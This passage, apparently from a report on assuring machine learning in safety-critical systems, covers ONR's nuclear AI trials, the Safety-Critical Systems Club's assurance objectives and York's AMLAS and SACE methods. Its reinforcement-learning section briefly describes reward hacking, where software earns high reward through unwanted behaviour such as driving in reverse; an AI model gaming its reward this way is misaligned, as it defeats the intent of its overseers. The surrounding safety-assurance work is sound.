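If 100 films in a batch of 10,000 contain actionable defects, a system that just meets the target misses ten. A radiographer who rechecks 5 per cent of the cleared films will find, on average, one missed defect in every two such batches. Sampling can reveal a serious decline in performance over time, but other safeguards, such as pressure tests or a second inspection method, have to catch most individual mistakes.

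Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which is dismantling Britain's older nuclear power stations, brought two uses of AI in managing waste. In the first, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge as they change shape, and the AI estimates how runny the sludge is. Staff then use the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage container. Sellafield has published an estimate that this could save £100 million to £500 million.

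The provisional target is for the AI to be right about at least two drops in every set of three. If it is right about each drop 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will do this in about 90 per cent of sets. But all three drops come from the same sludge and pass the same camera, so a single cause could make the AI wrong about all of them. The developers will probably train the AI on test materials with known properties, and will then have to show that what it learned also applies to real sludge, as the 2023 finding on transfer requires.

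The second use is sorting intermediate-level waste from low-level waste. The AI recognises particular items on camera, and a conventional gamma detector checks that they are radioactive. Staff currently identify the items by eye and, together with gamma checks, have sent no waste to the wrong category. The AI detects about 80 per cent of the items. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns the old sites, expects savings of more than £400 million if the technology works across its waste.

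The gamma detector will reveal the mistake if the AI picks out something harmless, but a radioactive item that the AI overlooks may never reach the detector. It would be safer to scan everything the AI leaves behind as well, although this might reduce the speed that makes the AI attractive.

### What the second trial added

ONR's technical findings from the second trial note that a more sensitive classifier misses fewer defects but raises more false alarms, and the dutyholder has to choose the balance when it sets the requirements. ONR also expects each project to define its own evidence for now, in proportion to what depends on the AI. The participants drew on AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning.

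The advice on phased deployment became more practical. An operator could begin with strict controls, count the AI's errors, and later remove controls that prove unnecessary. The facility has to be flexible enough from the start to allow this. Early results need careful interpretation, because even after 300 items without a sorting error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent.

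ONR was slightly less strict about transfer. The operator must still reassess the assurance case and validate the system again for a new use, but general lessons from the first use can speed this up. Not every later change requires full revalidation either. The operator should have a method for deciding which changes could affect the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it.

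The findings on suppliers were largely new. A dutyholder that buys an AI system remains legally accountable for it and must know enough to judge it, but ONR found that such knowledge is limited in the nuclear sector. The safety case needs evidence about the training data, which the supplier may regard as a trade secret. An update may change the system's behaviour and invalidate earlier tests. ONR therefore wants companies to consider evidence, updates and responsibility early in their dealings with suppliers. Companies must also know where any outside data, models and software come from, because an attacker could tamper with them.

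In 2023, the regulators expected AI expertise to come from outside the industry at first. Two further conclusions from the second trial were that AI specialists and application experts have to work together, both in companies and at the regulators, and that existing skills could decline. For example, a radiographer who stops reading routine films gets less practice but still has to judge the difficult ones and notice the AI's mistakes.

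ONR also moved from initial distrust to the appropriate level of trust that the three regulators had recommended in 2024. It warns that supervisors may tire, lose attention or struggle to take over in an emergency. This fits poorly with the view in the pilot that people should be needed to operate the glovebox only when the AI fails, which is when taking over is hardest.

### How much the 2026 finding proves

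ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. It added that it had limited information, that the report was not a formal regulatory position, and that a separate team would assess any real application. Whether either use can meet safety and environmental requirements depends on its detailed design.

The finding is some evidence against the industry's worry that ONR would reject any AI. But goal-setting law rarely rules out a technology in advance, so a fundamental incompatibility was always unlikely. The trial left open the harder question of whether each project's system is safe enough.

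The AI systems chosen for the trial were also relatively easy to assess. Each did a single task, learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before use. ONR excluded continuous learning and did not examine language models. In some projects, the AI had only a small role, and later steps would catch some of its errors. ONR wanted the trial to shift attention towards more autonomous and safety-significant uses, but a program that classifies radiographs has much less physical control than the robotic glovebox of 2023.

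The glovebox is still the harder test for existing regulation. Mulvana and colleagues found some incompatibilities between their approach and the current licence conditions. They also found that guidance on nuclear safety cases deals more with sites and facilities than with small systems. These findings are compatible with ONR's finding, which concerned simpler systems.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the 2026 finding. The report gives the main claims of the mock cases but not the detailed arguments for them, and ONR withheld some commercial information about the project. The partners had little time to comment on the report. ONR also had an interest in the result, because it had obtained the money to accelerate the use of AI.

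ONR announced that the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses "can be pursued safely" under existing regulation. The report doesn't support this, since the trial involved discussing proposals and produced no complete safety case. ONR also said the trial confirmed the advantage of goal-setting regulation over detailed rules. The trial may illustrate that advantage, but it did not test the same projects under detailed rules.

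ONR plans to review progress with its partners in early 2027. It is also considering whether industry should pay for future sandboxes or run its own, because government competitions don't always provide money when companies need it. Industry funding would make the timing easier but make it more important to separate the staff who advise in a sandbox from those who later assess the safety case.

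## The Safety-Critical Systems Club's assurance objectives

The nuclear regulators wrote their principles for one industry, but car makers, shipbuilders and hospitals have similar difficulties with learned software. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* is guidance for all of them. Volunteers in a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club published the first version in 2019 and had revised it three times by February 2024.

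### The working group

The third version, which the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) released at its annual symposium, lists 33 current contributors. Several worked for defence and aerospace companies such as BAE Systems, Thales and MBDA. Others came from the car industry, Dstl, NHS Digital, safety consultancies and universities. They took part as individuals, so the guidance does not bind their employers. Anyone may join the group by signing up to its mailing list and accepting its copyright policy.

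*SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (Alexander, 2018) explains why the guidance should cover every sector. Standards differed between industries, but many of the underlying problems looked alike, so common solutions seemed likely. Suppliers also had a commercial reason to want cross-sector guidance. Nvidia, for example, was already claiming that one of its chips had features to help customers comply with the car industry's safety standard. A supplier that also sells to makers of drones or medical scanners would rather not develop a new safety argument for each industry. The working group planned to disband once formal standards had caught up.

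Its members had seen earlier initiatives fail, often "drowning in a mire of complexity or vague generality", as Alexander and colleagues put it in 2018. They therefore decided to leave out ordinary safety engineering and not to impose a development process. They also decided to state objectives and leave the methods to developers, as does DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

### Three levels

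The third version has 44 objectives at three levels. The examples in this table again use the robot that patrols a store of radioactive drums.

| Level | Subject | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | A learned model, with the software and hardware that run it | 19 | A neural network that finds drums in camera pictures |
| Autonomy architecture | How the system around the model copes with faults, records information and handles updates | 11 | Checks on the camera, and a laser scanner as a backup |
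| Platform | What the whole machine must and must not do | 14 | The robot at work among drums, staff and other robots |

Each entry begins with the objective, a single sentence describing an outcome, then discusses why the outcome matters for safety and gives examples of how to achieve it. The examples are neither compulsory nor preferred, and only show that a developer can meet at least part of the objective. Developers may rearrange the objectives to suit their work, but the group expects evidence for each one.

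Designers could easily overlook some of the platform objectives. One requires them to justify every use of autonomy, because the group favours conventional technology wherever it is adequate. Another requires them to understand the robot's surroundings, including how these affect its backups. If the drum robot has both a camera and a laser scanner, fog that blocks the camera's view causes no accident by itself, but it leaves the robot without a backup, so a fault in the scanner could then cause a collision.

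### Whether the training data fits the task

One computation objective is "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." The drum robot's training pictures replace a written specification, so the developer has to argue that the pictures suit this task.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests evidence for two levels of network criticality. At the lower level, the developer documents how the data relates to the place of use and checks some typical samples. At the higher level, the developer also analyses the data with people who know the job, examines unusual samples, and checks that rare but important events are present. The training data at this level should also include inputs designed to mislead the network. For the drum robot, the developer might count the pictures of each type of drum at each distance and light level. Someone who works in the store might then notice that none of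 the pictures shows a drum under a plastic sheet.

The best training data may not exactly match the place where the system will be used. The group suggests that a network for recognising British road signs may become more robust if it is also trained on foreign ones. The labels also need attention, because some people labelling street pictures may call a person walking beside a bicycle a pedestrian and others a cyclist.

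### How to measure a trained network

Another objective reads "Algorithm performance is measured objectively." It covers only the method of measurement, because the required level of performance depends on the rest of the system.

Accuracy alone can be misleading when the important cases are rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test pictures show a fallen drum. A network that never reports a fallen drum classifies the other 9,800 correctly, so its accuracy is 98 per cent. A second network finds 180 of the fallen drums but raises 300 false alarms. It classifies 180 + 9,500 = 9,680 pictures correctly, so its accuracy is 96.8 per cent.

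Two other common measures, recall and precision, show the difference. Recall is the share of fallen drums that a network finds. It is zero for the first network and 90 per cent for the second. Precision is the share of a network's reports that are correct. For the second network it is 180 ÷ 480, or 37.5 per cent, so staff would get many false alarms.

These measures can still be misleading if the test pictures resemble the training pictures too closely. If someone photographed all the fallen drums under the same floodlight, the network may have learned to recognise the floodlight rather than the drums. The group therefore recommends an entirely independent data set for at least some of the tests, despite the cost. For the most critical systems, it also suggests checks for bias and, where feasible, formal methods.

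### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

At the architecture level, one objective is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The system must first detect that an input differs from the training data. The simplest check stores the smallest and largest value of each feature in that data. If the training pictures show drums 1 to 10 metres away in light of 50 to 500 lux, the check accepts any picture within both ranges.

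This check is easy to build but crude. If all the distant drums in the training data were in bright light, the check will still accept a distant drum in dim light. It will reject a picture taken at 510 lux, which is probably harmless. The group describes better methods, such as measuring how far an input lies from the nearest training sample, but someone has to choose the greatest acceptable distance. Another method is to train several networks and treat differences between their outputs as a warning, which takes more computing power.

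The system then has to respond. It could reuse the last good input, but a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels a metre in two seconds, so relying on an old picture soon becomes dangerous. It could also substitute a safe value, for instance by treating the space ahead as occupied, or reject the network's output.

Rejecting an answer brings in a further objective, "Incorrect computation outputs are tolerated." The group expects even the best learned component to make errors orders of magnitude more often than conventional safety-critical software. It describes three designs that could cope with this:

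- A conventional checker examines each answer and runs the network again if the answer is invalid. The drum robot would probably need a new picture, since many networks give the same answer to the same input every time.
- Several networks vote, which works poorly if they learned from much the same data.
- A conventional program runs beside the network and always behaves safely, though perhaps very slowly. A safety switch decides which of the two controls the machine.

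In the third design, most of the safety case can rest on the conventional program and the switch, much as it rests on the governor in the 2021 white paper. But the switch must recognise bad answers without blocking so many good ones that the network becomes useless. The group's suggestions for evidence at different levels of criticality cover only the computation objectives, so the developer has to decide what evidence to provide for this design. For the drum robot, it could be a proof of the switch's program, tests with deliberately unfamiliar pictures, and braking trials.

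### From the first version to the fourth

The first version, by Alexander, Ashmore, Banks and colleagues (2019), was a "draft for discussion" with objectives for the computation level only. The group thought readers would find this level easiest to comment on. It considered the objectives necessary but not sufficient for a safety argument.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) added the other two levels a year later. It also reworded the objectives as outcomes, which means an assessor can ask whether each one is true. For example, "Data should be acquired and controlled appropriately" became "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately".

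The 2022 version drew on experience from "a number of projects". This experience showed that one platform objective was unnecessary once the group had clarified a neighbouring one, so the group deleted it. The group also added advice on reinforcement learning and on matching the amount of evidence to the criticality of the system. Developers can no longer argue, as they could in 2020, that an objective does not need considering at all. They can argue only for treating it superficially, so even a minor system needs some answer to all 44 objectives.

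The abstract of the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) describes the same scope as before. The group moved its comparisons with other guidance into a separate document and does not plan to update them, because it is now confident in its own guidance. The club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page still directs readers to the third version, which it describes as a first step towards recognised good practice.

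### Who has used the objectives

The Club has published little about who uses the guidance, and it did not name the projects behind the 2022 revision. Its undated leaflet, *SCSC Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*, promotes the second version as "world leading" and mentions safety cases "on various systems" without naming any. The University of York recommends the objectives as complementary reading in SACE, its method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system, but York staff helped write the objectives.

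The deleted objective is probably the best public sign that the guidance has been used, since someone must have applied it closely enough to find that objective redundant. But the group said in 2022 that the objectives were not yet "proven through use" and that their justification was still much more theoretical than practical.

### Comparisons with other guidance

The group compared its objectives with five other documents to look for gaps. Two were York's Body of Knowledge on assuring autonomous systems and AMLAS, its method for machine learning. The others were a 2019 draft of UL 4600 (an American safety standard for autonomous products), the OECD's principles on AI, and ALTAI (a checklist for trustworthy AI by a European Union expert group).

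| Document | Main overlaps | What the Club leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Body of Knowledge | Safe behaviour, training data, monitoring in use | Legal approval, weighing risks against benefits, ethics |
| AMLAS | Safety requirements, data, testing of the model | Patterns for writing the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Hazards, cyber security, updates | Structure of the safety case, assessment of conformity |
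| OECD principles | Robustness, security, human intervention | Legal accountability |
| ALTAI | Accuracy, fallback plans, training for operators | Privacy law, effects on jobs, redress for people harmed |

The Club's guidance also covers matters that the group could not readily find in the Body of Knowledge, including faults in the software and hardware that support a learned model, and the behaviour of whole fleets. If every vehicle in a fleet receives an update on the same day, a new fault affects all of them at once. Keeping some vehicles on the old version limits the damage but leaves them with that version's known faults.

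The group found no significant omissions in any of the five comparisons. However, it compared only broad topics, and it acknowledged that meeting a matching objective might not provide enough evidence. For example, one question in ALTAI is whether a system has a "stop button" or a procedure for aborting an operation safely. The group matched this question to the objective "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", which a developer could meet without fitting a stop button. The comparisons were also not fully independent, because Richard Hawkins, who wrote the Body of Knowledge's structure and was the lead author of AMLAS, was one of the 33 contributors.

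*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), the separate Safety Critical Systems Club document that now contains the comparisons, describes their purpose as either finding a match or justifying an omission. Most of the omissions are deliberate. For example, the group considers ethics only where it affects safety, whereas the 2021 white paper calls for every hazard assessment to include ethical hazards.

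### What counts as "appropriate"

Words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", or their variants, appear in 12 of the 44 objectives, although the group says that it uses them "occasionally". One objective reads, in full, "The test environment is appropriate." A developer who tested the drum robot for an afternoon in an empty car park and one who built a replica of the store could both claim to have met it.

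The group defends its general wording by arguing that fixed thresholds would tie the guidance to one industry. A test that is thorough enough for a warehouse robot may be far too weak for a surgical one. The group therefore expects developers to describe and justify what they mean by "appropriate" for their own system. This resembles Britain's goal-setting law, which uses the equally general phrase "reasonably practicable".

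But the Club's objectives lack the decades of court decisions and established good practice that support the legal phrase. The comparison with aircraft software has the same weakness. Engineers who test ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have run, for example whether they have covered every branch. A typical neural network performs the same calculations on every picture, so testing it on a single picture may run nearly all its code but reveal almost nothing about its behaviour. Researchers have proposed counting which artificial neurons the tests activate, but the group says this is not directly equivalent. Assessors therefore have to judge whether a system has the "appropriate level of coverage" the group asks for without an agreed way to measure coverage.

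The group concedes part of the objection. In 2022 it listed as a known issue that the best way to meet an objective, or to show that a developer has met it, is often unclear. Its founders had warned in 2018 that general solutions are rarely practical until engineers have solved many specific cases.

The objectives are therefore too vague to determine whether a system passes, but an assessor can still use them as a list of questions. The 2022 advice on criticality makes the answers easier to judge. Where it is unclear how much evidence is enough, developers should list the plausible techniques they did not use and explain why, with very strong reasons if the system is highly critical. An assessor can then challenge a specific decision, such as the lack of an independent set of test images, instead of debating the word "appropriate". This works only if the assessor knows enough about machine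 learning to notice when a technique is missing from the list.

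## The University of York's methods for building a safety case

The Safety-Critical Systems Club leaves developers to decide how to meet its objectives and how to argue that they have done so. Two methods from the University of York provide guidance on much of this. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) deals with a single learned component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) deals with the whole system. Each method lists activities, names the documents they should produce, and supplies safety-case patterns, which are ready-made arguments in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the developer to fill in.

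### The "4+1" principles

The methods build on York's earlier work on ordinary software. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly looked for what the safety standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial control have in common. They found four principles, plus a fifth that applies to the other four. Autonomy makes all five harder to follow.

1. Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, read one key press as several, so a setting of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. A general requirement for correct software wouldn't direct anyone to this failure. The contribution of an autonomous system also includes its decisions, and in an open environment nobody can list every situation in which it will have to decide.
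2. Preserve the intent of the requirements while breaking them down into detail. In 1993 an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, tilted to one side. To prevent braking in mid-air, its software released the spoilers only if both main landing gears carried over 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. One gear was still in the air and the wheel on the ground was sliding, so neither condition was true. Two of the 70 people on board died, although the software had met its detailed requirements. In machine learning, the most detailed version of a requirement is a set of examples, which makes lost intent even harder to notice.
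3. Satisfy the requirements. Software probably shut down the engines of the Mars Polar Lander too early during its descent in 1999, and engineers had not adequately tested it against brief false signals from the landing sensors. A learned component has far more possible inputs than such a program, and proofs about it are harder to obtain.
4. Find and mitigate any other hazardous behaviour. On a Boeing 777 the software had stopped using a faulty accelerometer, but restarting the software erased the record of the fault. When the backup failed in 2005, the software went back to the faulty device. Engineers can look for such side effects in a design, but nobody designs the internal logic of a trained network.
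5. Match the confidence in the first four principles to the software's contribution to risk (the "+1"). At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection system, so the computerised one needs less evidence. Autonomy often removes a human backup, which increases the software's share of the risk.

York's argument patterns also began with ordinary software. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly described the claims they would expect in any software safety case. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) then explained how to base such arguments on the principles.

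### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Every stage has a pattern as one of its inputs and ends with the developer filling it in.

| Stage | Other inputs | Activities | Main claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
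| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Translate them into measurable requirements for the model, and validate the translation | The model meets the component's safety requirements |
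| 3. Data | Model requirements | Specify, collect and check three data sets | The data is sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and test data | Train several models, test them and choose one | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Model requirements; the model; verification data | Test the model independently, prove properties of it, or both | The model meets each requirement |
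| 6. Deployment | The model; system requirements and descriptions; operating scenarios | Install the model, plan for its errors and test the whole system | The component still meets its safety requirements in use |

The six patterns form one argument. The claim in stage 1 depends on the development of the model (stage 2) and its deployment (stage 6). The claim in stage 2 depends on two others, that the model requirements are valid and that the model meets them. Stage 5 supplies the evidence for the second. Stages 3 and 4 support the argument indirectly, by giving reasons to trust the data and the training behind that evidence. If a test fails, the developer may have to return to the data or even the requirements.

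### Pedestrians at a crossing

AMLAS takes its main example from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). Hawkins and colleagues quote figures as illustrative requirements and report no test results for them.

In stage 1, the detection component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The guidance doesn't derive this distance, but it would suit a car travelling at 40 miles an hour (17.9 metres per second) that reacts in one second and slows by 5 metres per second every second:

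17.9 × 1 + 17.9² ÷ (2 × 5) = 50 metres.

If a radar without learned software also detects obstacles, the developer may be able to set a less demanding requirement for the learned component.

In stage 2, the developer turns "identify" and "correct position" into properties of the model's output. The model draws a box around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. This requirement is not enough alone, because a model that draws no boxes also satisfies it. AMLAS therefore always demands requirements for performance and for robustness, meaning that the model still works when conditions vary. In the example they are:

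- Performance: the model finds any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and places them within 5 pixels of their actual position.
- Robustness: the model does this in all the lighting the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose.

The developer then has to validate the translation, by expert review or by simulating a car that meets the new requirements. Validation is needed because a model could meet the 5-pixel limit and still place a pedestrian ten metres too far away. For example, suppose a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away appear 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 50 = 30 pixels below the horizon. If the model places them at 25 pixels, the car will calculate a distance of 60 metres. A car with such a camera would need a stricter limit or another way to measure distance.

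The data requirements in stage 3 cover four properties:

- Relevance: the pictures come from cameras mounted much as they will be on the car, because aerial views would teach the model little.
- Completeness: the pictures cover all times of day, and lighting from sunshine to headlights on a rural road.
- Accuracy: the labels record each pedestrian's position in the same way, for example as the part of the body nearest the road.
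- Balance: no important group is too rare. In one data set for predicting kidney failure, 93.6 per cent of the patients were men.

Accurate labels can matter as much as a better model. In an eye disease study cited in the guidance, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists agreed on each label together instead of taking a majority vote.

For the crossing, the developer uses JAAD, an open data set with detailed labels and a wide range of poses. It contains only a limited range of crossings, so the developer has to justify using it. No data set will cover everything, so the developer should find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. A system that recognises 43 types of road sign, for example, would need data for 16,856 combinations just to cover seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction.

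Developers train models on one set of data and compare them on a second. A separate team fills a third set with difficult but realistic cases and keeps it secret, because developers who saw the cases might fix the model's failures on them without making it generally better.

In stage 4, the average result can hide a weakness. If a model finds the person in 95 per cent of 900 ordinary pictures but in only 75 per cent of 100 pictures with low sun, it succeeds in 93 per cent overall (855 + 75 = 930 out of 1,000). It meets the performance requirement on average but fails the robustness requirement, so the developer should collect more pictures with low sun and retrain the model.

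In stage 5, the separate team tests the chosen model on the secret pictures, perhaps blurring some to imitate a dirty lens. To support the figure of 0.93 with 95 per cent confidence, the model may miss at most 56 people in 1,000 pictures. This limit assumes that the pictures are independent, but neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. Formal verification can help, but a proof that the model's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly gives little assurance that the model will work in rain.

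Stage 6 deals with the errors that remain. In another version of the example, the model is correct on only 80 per cent of single frames, so the car accepts the majority result from several. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be correct about 94 per cent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a pedestrian behind a parked van is probably hidden in all five frames. Collecting five frames at ten frames a second also takes half a second, so a car that must still stop within 50 metres would have to slow from 40 to 36 miles an hour.

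### SACE and the whole vehicle

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to derive them. The first version appeared in July 2022, and the July 2026 revision mainly changed the final stage.

| Stage | Main inputs | Activities | Main claim of the pattern |
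|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Concept for the system | Define what it does autonomously, its operating domain and the scenarios it will meet | The context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Operating domain and scenarios | Analyse each decision the system may take | The developer has identified every hazardous scenario |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Operating context; hazardous scenarios; definition of "sufficiently safe" | Set requirements for the system as a whole | The concept sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario |
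| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above; current design | Break the requirements down for each part | The detailed requirements keep the original intent |
| 5. Design | Requirements at this level; design process | Design, review and justify | The design makes it possible to meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Operating domain; current design | Find failures the design could cause, and mitigate them | The developer manages these failures acceptably |
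| 7. Outside the context | Operating domain; conditions beyond it; risks that stakeholders accept | Plan how to recognise the boundary, cross it and limit risk beyond it | The system stays sufficiently safe outside its context |
| 8. Verification | Operating context; safe operating concept; requirements | Choose a strategy, justify a plan and carry it out | The evidence shows that the system meets each requirement |

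The definition of the operating domain has to describe the features that affect safety. "Walls" is too vague for an office robot, because its laser scanner may not detect a translucent wall. "People" is too vague for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, because children behave differently from adults. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

For stage 2, Hawkins and colleagues compare three things at each decision: the real situation, the system's estimate of it, and the options. Applied to the crossing, the method gives a table like this:

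| Pedestrian on the crossing? | Car's estimate | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Drive on | Collision |
| Yes | No | Drive on | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | The car behind may hit it |
| No | No | Drive on | Safe |

The two collisions count as one hazardous scenario, in which the car approaches the crossing while a pedestrian is on it and drives on. The York team leaves the car's estimate out of the definition because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause of the scenario. In the second row, the detector worked but the planning software failed, so a better detector would not have prevented the collision. The fourth row shows that a false alarm can also be dangerous.

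The safe operating concept states how the system must behave to prevent or mitigate these scenarios. Its requirements describe behaviour that someone outside the car could observe, such as "the car shall stop before an occupied crossing". Requirements for the car's components come in later stages. The concept may also define a reduced operating domain for use after a fault. If the car lost its long-range sensors and could detect pedestrians only 20 metres away, its top speed under the earlier stopping formula would be 10 metres per second, or about 22 miles an hour. At that speed it could still take its passengers somewhere safe. Alternatively, the car could stay in its normal domain but hand some of the driving to a person.

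SACE does not define "sufficiently safe". The York team cites a Law Commission consultation that offered the public three benchmarks for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. SACE also does not cover legal or ethical acceptability, though York has a separate ethics argument.

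### Beyond the operating domain

A system may leave its domain even when it is working correctly. Flash floods can reach a car before it can avoid them, and an agricultural robot approved for rain but not snow may be working when the rain turns to sleet. The developer therefore has to show that the system detects the boundary, crosses it safely and has a strategy for limiting risk outside the domain. The safest strategy may be to return to the domain, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises again. A car that leaves its domain because of the weather can't reverse the change, so it needs a different strategy.

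The boundary in the software usually has to be simpler and stricter than the real one. A drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of up to 20, might use a single limit of 12. A car that can't measure rainfall might use the fastest setting of its automatic wipers instead. If the wind hovers around 12 kilometres an hour, the drone could switch repeatedly between being inside and outside the boundary, so it may be better to treat the drone as outside for a minimum time.

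Handing control to a person is the most obvious strategy, and AMLAS gives the example of a self-driving car that returns control to the driver when the light fades. But Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can take around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. A car moving at 40 miles an hour travels more than 600 metres in that time, so it would have to predict nightfall and start the handover well before its cameras became unreliable.

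### How AMLAS fits inside SACE

SACE repeats stages 4 to 6 at each level of the design. A team might divide the car into sensing, control and actuation, then divide control into perception, decision and planning. When it reaches a component that uses machine learning, such as the pedestrian detector, the team then uses AMLAS. SACE supplies the 50-metre requirement and the argument for it. A developer who used AMLAS alone would have to find both elsewhere.

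The team also has to feed test results back into the safety analysis of the whole car. If the detector performs poorly in low sun, adding a different sensor or reducing the car's speed may be easier than perfecting the model. SACE describes a similar problem with a passenger shuttle whose cameras work poorly in intense, low sunlight, so that it might drive too close to a footpath.

### What users found hard

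The fullest published test of AMLAS comes from Sweden, where Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they say they believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of its authors. They published both the software and the safety case for reuse. The case was large even though they had chosen a minimal operating domain, as AMLAS calls for 34 separate pieces of safety evidence.

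Their first lesson was that simulated images limit the validity of negative examples, which teach the model what is not a pedestrian. This is probably because a simulator contains far fewer objects that could be mistaken for pedestrians than a real street does. A low false-alarm rate in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle will rarely brake needlessly on real roads.

The second lesson was that measuring object detection is unintuitive, so the team needed internal training. One common measure is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A score of 0.5 or more often counts as a success. A box with twice the correct area can therefore pass, even though it is about 41 per cent too large in each dimension and would fail York's 10 per cent requirement.

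Borg and colleagues' third lesson was that the whole project team has to agree on the trade-offs in the formula for choosing between candidate models, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed pedestrian. They consider their evidence sufficient for the simulated system, but their safety case does not cover deliberate attacks.

In nuclear work, participants in ONR's second trial drew on AMLAS. For health care and space, York's two guides offer illustrations rather than finished safety cases. In one example, software sorts patients with eye disease by urgency. It classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists who judged the same patients did so 20 times. Hawkins and colleagues use the comparison to show that the seriousness of each type of error matters as well as the total number of errors. They also suggest a six-month hospital trial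 in which clinicians can overrule the software. SACE also describes a satellite that loses contact with the ground and must turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands to protect itself.

Others have proposed additions. The 2023 paper *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, for instance, describes an extension to SACE's verification stage.

### Reinforcement learning

AMLAS is designed for fixed sets of labelled data, but software that learns by trial and reward creates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to such software. The largest change is in stage 3, which produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three data sets. The four data properties apply to the simulator. For instance, it has to reproduce the real physics accurately,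 and the training plan has to make the software explore widely enough.

The requirements change too, because a single movement is rarely safe or unsafe by itself and developers have to judge whole sequences. They also have to look for "reward hacking", in which the software earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could endanger its load.

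In the example, a simulated vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It should avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. It earns a reward for approaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

| Requirement | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Verification, random starts (500 trials) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking (based on 5,000 trials) |
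|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared ready in the developers' test. When the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it failed to meet two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3, and they plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. The result supports York's insistence that a separate team look for difficult cases.

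### A complete pattern with weak evidence

A developer can fill in every box of a pattern and still have a poor safety case. The diagram looks much the same whether the box marked "test results" refers to a thorough trial or a careless one. Critics have made similar objections to safety cases in general.

In the vehicle example, Imrie and colleagues treat the random trials as evidence that the vehicle meets all three requirements, but the evidence is weak for two of them. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps. The average was 15.5, but many missions could have spent much longer there. The first requires the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions. It did so in 602 of the 1,000 internal trials, but it needed about 626 successes to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate meets that target. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain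 on this measure, since 57.6 per cent of 250 trials is only six successes short of the target.

The formal properties also contain an error. In the paper, state 2 is a collision and state 3 is arrival at the goal, but the printed properties swap the two numbers, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense, but properties with this error would still fit a pattern.

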